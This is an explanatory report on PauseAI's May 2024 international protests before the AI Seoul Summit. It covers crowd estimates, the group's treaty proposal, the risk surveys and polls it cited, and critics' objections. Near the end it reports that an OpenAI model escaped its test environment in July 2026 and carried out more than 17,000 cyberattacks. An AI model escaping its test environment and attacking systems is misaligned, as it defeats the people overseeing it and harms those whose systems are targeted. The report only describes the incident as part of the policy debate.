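# PauseAI's international protests before the AI Seoul Summit, 13 May 2024

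## What happened on 13 May 2024 and how many took part

On Monday 13 May 2024, supporters of PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands a year earlier, demonstrated in thirteen countries. Ministers were due to meet the following week at the AI Seoul Summit, the second intergovernmental summit on AI safety, and the protesters wanted them to begin negotiating a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI models. About 20 people turned out in London, and reports from San Francisco range from "about a dozen" to "dozens". Nobody seems to have published figures for the other cities.

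### From an open letter to the street

The demand for a pause is slightly older than PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for an "immediate pause" to large AI experiments (Hurst, 2023, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*). The pause would last six months and cover any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that more than 1,000 researchers and tech leaders had signed, and by late May PauseAI was citing over 27,000 signatures.

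Joep Meindertsma, a software engineer, launched PauseAI in May 2023. He had taken a break from running a technology company to work on it, according to *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023), and by mid-June the group had nearly 300 members. He told Khatsenkova there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within the next couple of months. Nobody did so in that time, but his concern explains why he was in a hurry.

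Meindertsma did not expect the labs to stop just because someone asked them to. He argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, and that a country would face much the same problem. He therefore wanted one government to call an international summit where countries would agree to a moratorium. PauseAI was asking for a summit before any government had announced one, and its May 2024 protests continued that plan.

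PauseAI protested at the Microsoft Innovation Center in Brussels on 23 May 2023, choosing the venue because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the press release from PauseAI (2023) called on governments, and the EU in particular, to organise a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society is prepared. Brussels was one of the group's first protests, but PauseAI's list of past protests includes earlier ones at Google DeepMind in London, starting on 19 May, and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. By February 2024 the list had grown to fifteen entries, two of them marked as not officially PauseAI's. Five of the official protests took place in London before the end of July 2023, and there were others in New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands.

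A week after the Brussels protest, more than 350 researchers and executives, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI, the campaigners' central worry, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause. In June Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, acknowledged a potential "existential" threat from AI built without safeguards, and his government later called a summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. PauseAI had the summit it wanted within six months of its founding, although nothing suggests that its protests were the reason.

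The group held its first international protest on 21 October 2023, to reach delegates before they left for Bletchley. An organiser's post from the day before, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, announced seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. Activists in London were to meet in Parliament Square for what *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) reported as their "biggest protest yet". *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023), a newsletter from an allied group, later confirmed that the protests went ahead. Neither Foot's article nor the newsletter gives a headcount.

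Eleven days later PauseAI protested with placards at Bletchley Park. By then it expected little from the summit. Matt Clifford, who was organising the event for the prime minister, had said that pausing AI development "now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. PauseAI (2023) quoted both remarks in its press release. Protesters could not get near the delegates. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) describes rain, road blocks and metal fences that kept her from getting close enough to see the grass.

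At the AI Safety Summit, governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. The declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and affirms that understanding those risks is urgent. Campaigners could quote that language to the governments, but in May 2024 they were still waiting for a binding rule to back it up.

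The last protest on PauseAI's list before the international day took place at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on the evening of 12 February 2024, as staff were leaving work. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported dozens of people. The protest was a response to OpenAI's deletion of a ban on military uses from its terms in January. Days after the deletion, news came out that the company was working with the Pentagon. PauseAI organised the protest with a second group, No AGI, which opposed building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) under any circumstances. Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI's American branch, instead wanted a global and indefinite pause "until it's safe."

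### What the Seoul summit was to be

Sunak had promised a summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology. Britain and South Korea hosted the second one together on 21 and 22 May 2024, and planned it to be smaller than Bletchley. Two weeks before the protests, Daily Sabah's *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), a Reuters story, reported that national leaders would meet by video on the first day and technology ministers would meet in person in Seoul on the second. The organisers had always billed it as a "mini summit" to fill the gap before a full gathering in Paris, which the French government had postponed until 2025.

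Many of those who went to the Bletchley summit were not going to the one in Seoul. The governments of Canada and the Netherlands, PauseAI's home country, declined. The EU did not rule out sending someone, but its three chief technology regulators would not go. The United States said it would send representatives but did not name them. Mozilla was skipping Seoul to concentrate on the Paris summit, and Google DeepMind welcomed the Seoul summit but would not confirm its attendance. Hinton had turned down his invitation because an injury made it hard for him to fly.

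Reuters reported on 29 April that Brazil's government was still considering the invitation, since it was hosting a G20 event the same week. Two weeks later KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that Brazil had opted out, citing Reuters. Brazil may have decided in between, or KQED may have mistaken its indecision for a refusal.

The drop was due partly to scheduling and partly to the format, since a leaders' session by video gives a head of government no reason to travel. Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Reuters that nothing would live up to a first gathering of its kind. Reuters also reported that in the six months since Bletchley, attention had moved from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI consumes, and to who controls the market. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, doubted that governments could go much beyond the broad wording of the Bletchley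 Declaration.

The change of mood was bad news for PauseAI, whose case rests on extinction risk, but the scheduling was not. After the summit, CSIS, a Washington think tank, acknowledged in its analysis *The AI Seoul Summit* that attendance had fallen, but said this was to be expected given how the hosts had billed the event. That seems to explain the lower attendance, but it doesn't explain why the conversation had drifted.

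Because the guest list was small, Meindertsma addressed his statement for 13 May to the attendees. He said only "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" could stop the race, presumably meaning the ministers and other heads of delegation at the in-person session.

### The day, city by city

The fullest account of the London protest is Gordon's (2024) TIME article, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. She reported "20 or so" protesters outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI policy in the UK, which co-hosted the summit. They chanted, hoping policymakers would notice, and Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, gave a speech. Gordon also talked to Tara Steele, a freelance writer who had seen demand for freelance work fall since ChatGPT came out, and Anthony Bailey, whose placard compared the human race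 to Russian roulette. Gordon was there in person and took the article's photograph, and her estimate is the best available for any city that day.

In San Francisco the protesters returned to OpenAI, in the city's Mission District. KQED reported "about a dozen" of them there on Monday morning, with signs urging the engineers to quit their jobs. *OpenAI launches new AI model GPT-4o, a conversational digital personal assistant* (Phan 2024), from the local television station ABC7, reports "dozens". Both reports quote the same PauseAI spokesman, Liron Shapira, so they are almost certainly about the same event. The two reporters may have been there at different times, or ABC7 may have used "dozens" loosely. KQED illustrated its story with an old agency picture of a phone, so the picture can't be used to check the count. The lower figure deserves somewhat more weight because it is more specific,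 and because a reporter is less likely to describe forty people as "a dozen" than fifteen as "dozens".

That morning OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a livestream. The model could take in and produce text, images and sound, hold a spoken conversation in real time and read a person's mood from their face. OpenAI was making it free to all users. KQED asked the company for comment on the protest and got no reply.

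The protest seems to have fallen on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4o launch by chance. An early draft of the event page by PauseAI (2024) ties the date to the Seoul summit and doesn't mention a launch. Because of the coincidence, two local stories about OpenAI's product news included the protest. PauseAI wanted to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, introduced GPT-4o as having "GPT-4 level intelligence" at a much higher speed. If she was right, GPT-4o was at PauseAI's proposed limit and not clearly above it.

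The sources give little detail about the protests outside those two cities. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), from an AI news site, names New York, Sydney and São Paulo as well as London. Gordon's list of countries adds Germany and Norway. The German protest was probably in Berlin, which PauseAI's draft page lists (misspelt, and with its link still to be added), but no source names a Norwegian city. Neither Gordon nor DailyAI identifies the other seven of Gordon's thirteen countries.

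A local club in Portland, Oregon, also announced a protest. Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality's *PauseAI Protest* (2024) suggests that the organisers had a small event in mind. Members would make signs in the lobby of someone's apartment building at 4:30 pm, walk to Pioneer Square, protest there for an hour from 5:45, and then walk back for a debrief and drinks. It is unclear whether the protest went ahead.

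No local press reports of the protests have surfaced from Germany, Norway, Brazil or Australia. PauseAI's list of media coverage includes the DailyAI article, but no title that is recognisably a local story about 13 May from any of those countries. The activity log of PauseAI's Australian branch has no entries for 2024, but little can be concluded from that because the log is patchy. It dates a protest at a Sam Altman talk in Melbourne to February 2023, three months before PauseAI existed.

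### Adding it up

| Place | Source | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | Gordon | 13 countries, six of them named |
| All sites | DailyAI | 14 cities, four of them named |
| London | Gordon | "20 or so" people |
| San Francisco | KQED | "about a dozen" people |
| San Francisco | Phan | "dozens" of people |
| New York, Sydney, São Paulo | DailyAI | protest reported, no headcount |
| Berlin | PauseAI | protest planned, no headcount |
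| Portland | Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality | protest planned, no headcount |

The counts of thirteen countries and fourteen cities are consistent only if each country other than the United States had exactly one protest, since San Francisco and New York are both in the United States. If the Portland protest went ahead, there were at least fifteen cities, and one of the two counts is wrong. Both counts probably come from PauseAI's plans rather than from anyone checking on the ground. A reporter in London could hardly have verified protests on several continents, and Gordon's article went online at 23:20 UTC, or 4:20 p.m. in Portland, well before the protesters there were due in Pioneer Square.

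Neither PauseAI nor the press appears to have published an overall headcount, so the totals here are rough calculations, not reported figures. If none of the fourteen cities drew more than London's 20, the total was at most about 280. If London had 20 and the other thirteen had a dozen each, it was 176. If San Francisco drew 40, which would be consistent with "dozens", the ceiling rises to 300. These ceilings assume that London was typical of the larger protests, but there is no evidence either way for eleven or twelve of the cities.

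Between October 2023 and May 2024, the number of locations doubled from seven to fourteen and the number of countries rose from six to thirteen. There is no sign that the crowds at each site had grown. In San Francisco, the one city with a figure from a few months earlier, the February protest had also drawn "dozens". By May 2024 PauseAI had people in more countries who were willing to organise protests. Larger crowds in one place came later. In February 2026, a London march that PauseAI helped to organise drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. That is about as many as the highest of these estimates for all the 13 May 2024 protests combined.

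## What the protesters asked for and why

On the event page for 13 May, PauseAI told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and to make regulation and hardware restrictions apply before training starts. It asked AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. It also asked the people invited to Seoul to put safety ahead of economic growth, saying that everyone knew AI could make countries richer but that this was not the reason for the summit.

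PauseAI wanted the rules to apply before training because it is very hard to control how a new capability spreads once a company has achieved it. A trained model is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies or steals them has the capability too. A safety check just before release could come too late to prevent that.

PauseAI thought many people in the industry were scared of what AI could do but were stuck in a race. It therefore did not ask companies to stop on their own, but asked for something they could do without falling behind. It wanted those that had signed statements about extinction to show that they would prefer not to build the technology if they had the choice. PauseAI made this the main demand of the London march in February 2026, calling it the first step towards binding international regulation (PauseAI, 2026).

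Little of this was new in May 2024. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* had made the same demand of policymakers in October 2023. In it, the organiser justified protesting by arguing that politicians were mostly meeting the chief executives of AI companies, and that this lobbying was why no draft law would delay superintelligence.

### The treaty proposal

Behind the demands was a longer proposal. The version by PauseAI (2024) described here dates from October 2024, five months after the protests, but DailyAI had already reported the planned agency and quoted the argument for a global pause in May. The proposal has four main steps:

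1. Governments negotiate a treaty at a summit, and every UN member state signs it.
2. The treaty creates an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It approves large training runs and new deployments, and holds regular meetings on the progress of safety research.
3. Developers may train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed.
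4. Developers may deploy a model only once it has no dangerous capabilities, which independent testers would have to establish.

A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's. The capability test is needed because a better algorithm could produce a stronger model without crossing either numerical limit. Much smaller training runs would also need the agency's approval. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example, a thousandth of the size that triggers the pause.

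PauseAI suggests detecting violations of a pause by tracking the specialised chips used to train AI, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. It thinks this could work because only a few companies make the chips and the equipment used to manufacture them.

The proposal does not cover narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. KQED reported that the group was not asking for a pause in "more routine AI products". The proposal also has no provision for withdrawing models already on sale, so ChatGPT's users could presumably have kept using it.

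The pause has no set end date and would last until developers know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the first condition may never be met, in which case the pause would be permanent. PauseAI also thinks that even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to control.

A long pause would also need more and more enforcement. Training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, and PauseAI expects that someone could eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Tracking large data centres would then be of little use. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips. These measures are much more drastic than anything on the event page. The group also acknowledges that a badly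 implemented pause could backfire.

Other people have proposed similar institutions. DailyAI pointed out that Sam Altman, whose company the San Francisco protesters picketed, had also suggested an agency like the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites PauseAI's proposal alongside academic ones, including a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues for certifying whole jurisdictions.

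### Why a treaty, and why ministers

PauseAI's case for protesting before a summit can be put as four claims:

- AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them.
- Companies are in a race that none of them can safely leave alone, and so are countries.
- Only a halt that applies to all of them at once will last.
- Countries agree to such things by treaty, so the people to persuade are the ministers who could negotiate one.

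Liron Shapira, the group's spokesman in San Francisco, argued for the first of these. He told KQED that AI was entering a regime "that nobody understands", with "no turning back once we get there", and that companies were only "a few more steps" from exceeding human intelligence. Governments have waited for accidents before regulating many other technologies. But if people can't undo a mistake with a superintelligent system, the rules have to come first, even though nobody can say exactly which model will be the dangerous one.

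Meindertsma had been making the race argument since 2023. It describes a standard collective action problem, in which whoever stops alone falls behind and leaves the danger in place. Yet in its proposal, PauseAI also calls on individual countries to pause right away, especially the United States, or even California by itself, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. The two positions are compatible if a national pause is a way to buy time, since PauseAI doubts only that a country would keep one up for long while its rivals carried on.

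PauseAI argued that a joint halt was possible as well as necessary, because advanced AI takes an enormous amount of deliberate effort. "AGI is not inevitable," the group wrote in a post that DailyAI quoted, because it requires "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware. Those requirements would let a government that wanted to stop the work find where it was being done.

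PauseAI argues in *Why we need AI Safety Summits* that a treaty requires countries to negotiate in person, and so "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." The group says the 13 May protest was also meant to get ministers to attend, since some were not planning to.

PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* suggests requiring attendees to learn about AI safety beforehand and then teaching them for a few days at the summit itself, which would have filled the two days the actual summit lasted. Attendees would start with neural networks and the AI market, then study the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue what its makers intend) and the policy options, and only then negotiate the treaty.

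PauseAI cites two precedents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the production and consumption of substances that deplete the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the layer has been gradually recovering. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 led to bans or severe restrictions on several persistent organic pollutants, including the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. These pollutants are toxic, last a long time and build up in living things.

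Both treaties show that countries can agree to give up something useful. They also fit the race argument quite well, because a country that bans the pollutants at home still receives them from other countries, carried long distances by air and water. PauseAI thinks a country with a national ban would likewise still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere. The comparison is weaker in that both treaties restricted chemicals already in use and measurable in the environment, while PauseAI wanted governments to ban something before anyone had built it, based on expert warnings.

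### Where the numbers came from

To show that those warnings were serious, PauseAI wrote on the event page that average estimates of the probability of AI destroying humanity ranged from 9% to 40%. It called this outcome not only possible "but also likely", which is strictly speaking wrong, since even the highest of those averages is below 50%.

The 9% seems to come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* had given the range as 14% to 40%. The AI Impacts survey, published in January 2024, reported that the mean answer to one question had fallen from 14% to 9%. PauseAI also lists a survey in which the British public gave a 9% chance of extinction, but its event page attributed the warnings to scientists.

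The question behind the 9% was not purely about extinction. The researchers assumed that machines would one day reach a high level of general ability, and then divided 100% between possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also put one of three more direct questions to each of several groups of respondents, and these gave higher averages:

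| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 9% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 19.4% | 10% |

PauseAI used the lowest of the available mean estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. But the medians are a better guide to what the typical researcher thinks, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the means up. The answers are also rather unstable. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave a higher figure.

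The 40% figure is weaker. Techopedia reported that AI engineers surveyed by the investment firm Amplify Partners put the chance that AI could destroy the world at around 40% on average. The respondents were building products with AI and were not mainly researchers studying its risks. PauseAI's own *List of p(doom) values* describes the engineers' mean as an estimate and warns that the "survey methodology may be flawed", but the event page omitted this warning.

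Some AI researchers thought even the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their concern and noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI catastrophe. Survey results do depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. The study attributes the gap partly to the fact that the audience chose to attend.

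PauseAI's argument does not depend on the higher estimates, because even a 5% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in almost any other industry. A bigger difficulty is that the researchers who gave these estimates disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. They agreed much more on safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

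The public was keener to slow AI development. PauseAI's "over 70%" probably refers to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the institute in July 2023, and 72% preferred to slow AI development while 8% preferred to speed it up. The institute advocates AI regulation. PauseAI wrote only of "surveyed people", without specifying American voters.

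Its other figure, that over 60% want regulation to prevent superintelligent AI, is harder to trace. It may come from a survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, in which 63% of Americans supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* also lists a British poll in which over 60% favoured a treaty banning superintelligence. An American poll on the same page found less support for such a treaty, with 49% in favour and 20% against. That is still a comfortable lead, but 49% is well below the 72% who wanted to slow AI down, and a treaty is closer to what PauseAI was asking for than a general slowdown.

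Wording matters a lot in these polls. When the polling firm Public First let people choose to continue at about the same pace, 39% did so and 33% wanted to slow down, according to AI Impacts. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which reports the Sentience Institute's results, 71% supported regulation to slow AI when asked if they supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked if they opposed it. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some people seem to agree with whatever the pollster puts to them.

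More recent polls have had similar results to the ones PauseAI used. A survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the original pause letter, found that 64% wanted no AI at or above human level until it is proven safe and controllable, according to PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that a smaller share, 37%, were concerned that AI could end the human race. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the reverse. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a round-up by an advocacy group, concludes that opinion has turned more sharply against AI in the last few years.

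### Slogans and personal reasons

Protesters in London chanted "stop the race, it's not safe", and one sign in San Francisco read "When in doubt, pause". Protesters with signs urging engineers to quit were asking individuals to stop without waiting for anyone else, which PauseAI did not expect whole companies to do. In a statement, Meindertsma kept to the official plan, saying "We need an international treaty."

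"We are not anti-technology. We love that GPT can be useful," Shapira told Phan. But he said it was too soon for superhuman intelligence, because researchers did not yet know how to make it safe.

The protesters had a wider range of complaints. Gideon Futerman, the student who gave a speech in London, told Gordon that AI companies had shown "they cannot be trusted" by how they treated their workers and by "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. PauseAI's proposal would address some of this by banning training on copyrighted material and making developers liable for crimes committed with their systems, but PauseAI presents both measures mainly as ways to slow the technology down.

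Anthony Bailey accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits, but worried that companies would naturally build the kinds people could lose control of, because those were also the most profitable.

Tara Steele, the freelance writer, told Gordon that she was protesting mainly because of the danger from future models. She said that warnings about it from Turing Award winners and AI company chiefs "aren't getting through to the general public." She also found her loss of work "kind of just sad, emotionally," but a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have brought that work back.

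## How the press and critics responded

Few direct responses to the protests have surfaced. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment, and the closest thing to published criticism was a few sceptical paragraphs in DailyAI. The serious objections to the protesters' demands come from the wider debate about pausing AI, much of which came before the protests.

### The coverage

Gordon gave the protesters the most space. She explained that experts do not understand the inner workings of systems like ChatGPT and could badly misjudge how a more powerful system would act, perhaps one with access to dangerous weapons. She also cited a US government-commissioned report, published that March, which compared the danger advanced AI posed to global security with the introduction of nuclear weapons. She called experts "somewhat divided". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers"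 of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), had warned of human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, strongly disagreed. These three are a small sample, and the much larger AI Impacts survey had been out for four months.

KQED treated the protest as a story about international policy. It quoted the Bletchley Declaration and noted that California lawmakers had advanced roughly 30 AI bills that year. Liron Shapira, PauseAI's spokesman, hoped regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority, a much smaller step than a treaty. KQED also wrote that PauseAI wanted to pause systems more powerful than "ChatGPT", but the group's limit was GPT-4. The free version of ChatGPT had until then run on a model older than GPT-4, so some readers may have thought the protesters wanted to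 stop models that already existed.

Phan's ABC7 story covered the launch of GPT-4o and gave the protest a few lines. She wrote that not everyone was "on board with the changes", which made the protest sound like a complaint about the new features, and she did not mention Seoul. Her outside expert, Ahmed Banafa of San José State University, talked about the product. He said approvingly that AI was advancing "very fast, more than what we expect", which is close to what the protesters were saying.

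DailyAI was the only one of the four to ask whether "sit-ins, placards, and handing out leaflets" would be enough to move world leaders. Its writer, Eugene van der Watt, thought protests had brought about action on genetically modified food, nuclear weapons and climate change, but that more leaders accepted those dangers than AI's. He also thought worries about future AI had to compete with excitement about benefits people were already getting. He relied on PauseAI's website and its posts on X, and quoted no individual protester.

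None of the four articles quotes a minister or official responding to the protests, although PauseAI was trying to reach ministers and Gordon was standing outside a ministry. None of the reporters asked how governments would enforce a pause or what would happen if China refused to join. TIME reported that the protesters wanted a freeze but did not mention the treaty they wanted to bring it about. The only named opponent is LeCun, whose remark was five months old and not about PauseAI.

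### LeCun: fear will cost people the benefits

LeCun said in December 2023 that "AI will bring a lot of benefits to the world", but that people were exploiting fear of it and "we're running the risk of scaring people away from it." He was arguing that the danger is exaggerated and that exaggerating it does harm.

PauseAI replies in *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* that AI could be very beneficial but "could also be quite problematic", and that more time would let people work out how to develop it safely. It advises anyone who thinks the biggest risks don't exist to compare their estimate with those of experts and see if they can justify the difference. This is reasonable advice for a layperson but less effective as a reply to LeCun, who is one of the experts.

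PauseAI has a better answer on the benefits, because its proposal leaves narrow AI and existing products alone. A pause would affect only the benefits of models nobody has built yet. People would get those benefits late, or never if the pause didn't end, and PauseAI accepts that it might not. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent pause, but its strength depends on the probability of catastrophe, which he and Hinton disagree about.

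### Enforcement, and handing the lead to the less careful

The objections about enforcement are more awkward for PauseAI because some come from people who take the risk seriously. In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on pausing AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that advocates should defend the pause that real governments would probably introduce rather than the one they would impose if they could.

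She thought a pause covering every major country was highly unlikely. Each country would stand to gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. If only some Western countries paused, she expected their least safety-conscious researchers to start working for labs elsewhere, if necessary from home. Illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Legal labs would look for loopholes, for example by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. (PauseAI's later proposal covers this last case, at least on paper, because it also counts a model's expected capabilities.)

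Belrose did not want a successful global pause either, because she thought any global authority strong enough to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She also feared war, and quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

PauseAI's main reply is that governments could track the chips, as its treaty proposal suggests. In *Mitigating pause failures*, which was online by the time of the protests, PauseAI argues that large training runs are hard to hide because the machines need custom buildings and immense amounts of energy. It says the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain tightly enough to keep chips from uncooperative states. It thinks non-state groups would probably need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to train an AGI in secret.

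PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a later page, goes through the supply chain company by company:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, and PauseAI names Samsung as the only other manufacturer that can produce them.
- A few American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips.

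OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing about $10,000 each, according to the same page, so the chips alone were worth some $250 million. It would be hard to buy that much equipment unnoticed. PauseAI also lists ten ways to verify a pause, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, and is fairly candid about how cheaters could evade them. For instance, satellites can miss underground sites, and owners can disable trackers.

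All this is a decent answer to the worry about secret labs, though a weaker one to the worry about China. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* claims that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to pause cutting-edge development, because China and everyone else "seem pretty far behind". But *Building the Pause Button* reports that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, can already produce AI chips about three years behind the leading process, despite export controls and a high rate of defects. The existing chokepoints may therefore not last as long as the pause would need to.

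The two sides also disagree about precedent. PauseAI points to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, and to human cloning. In 2005 the United Nations made a non-binding call for a cloning ban, some 60 countries have since banned cloning fully or partly, and nobody has verifiably cloned a human being. Belrose had already dismissed the chemical weapons ban as a guide, arguing that AGI would be far more useful than any chemical weapon. The same objection applies to cloning, which offers a government very little. Nuclear weapons are the better comparison, and both sides cite them. PauseAI credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with dissuading many countries from building a bomb, while Belrose notes that the major powers rushed to build one. Both are right, but PauseAI wants a treaty in place before a similar rush to build AGI, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the rush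 for the bomb.

Some critics argue against a unilateral American pause, which PauseAI has not proposed. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps asking what happens if America pauses and China doesn't. The exasperated supporter answers that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes PauseAI's statement that its proposed treaty "also needs to be signed by China." The supporter admits that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, and would be happy to debate that instead.

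Belrose had a similar exchange in 2023 in the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*. Someone defended a national pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible, and accused her of attacking a straw man. She replied that calling a national pause a stop-gap doesn't mean a global one will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if a global one never came. PauseAI has no good answer on its pages, and the question is fair because PauseAI itself calls for America to go first.

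President Trump has also made the race argument. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, he said he was "looking at controls" but did not want restrictions that meant "we come in second to China", according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Could a pause make AI less safe?

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was meant to make time for. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and mostly produced theory, which in her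 view had done very little good and possibly some harm.

Her other main worry was hardware. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Once the pause ended, developers could use all that extra computing power at once, and AI might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to correct mistakes. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Ending the pause gradually would reduce it, but she doubted that politicians would manage that.

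One critic complained that proposals such as PauseAI's left out hardware. By October 2024, PauseAI's proposal included considering limits on better chips. If governments adopted them, these limits would shrink the hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and could speed AI development once it ends.

Others in the debate looked for a pause with fewer of these drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the week, describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would readily approve small models and trivial new uses of old ones, and monitor frontier models for signs of danger, for example by testing whether they could hack computers or spread copies of themselves. A pause might then last only until the agency was running. Another contributor proposed agreeing in advance on a pause that would take effect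 under set conditions. PauseAI's treaty includes a similar agency, but keeps the pause in place until developers can guarantee safety.

A later post, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, defends a pause against another critic, Anton Leicht. It plays down the overhang, arguing that AI progress will speed up far more once AI systems do the research without humans. It also rejects the idea that a pause is a gamble on getting a better starting position later, saying the point is to use the time to improve the present one. A commenter who appears to be Leicht replies that a pause would push motivated people towards methods designed to escape notice, which might not depend on the multinational chip supply chain at all. If so, governments would make PauseAI's best means of enforcement ineffective by using it.

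The escape of OpenAI's model in July 2026 supports both sides of this argument. Belrose had been confident that developers could shape a model's motives because they can inspect and adjust everything inside it, and a model that breaks out of its tests makes that confidence look premature. On the other hand, researchers could hardly have studied this failure in GPT-4. Nobody has tried a pause, so there is no direct evidence of how one would affect safety research.

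### Too mild or too alarming?

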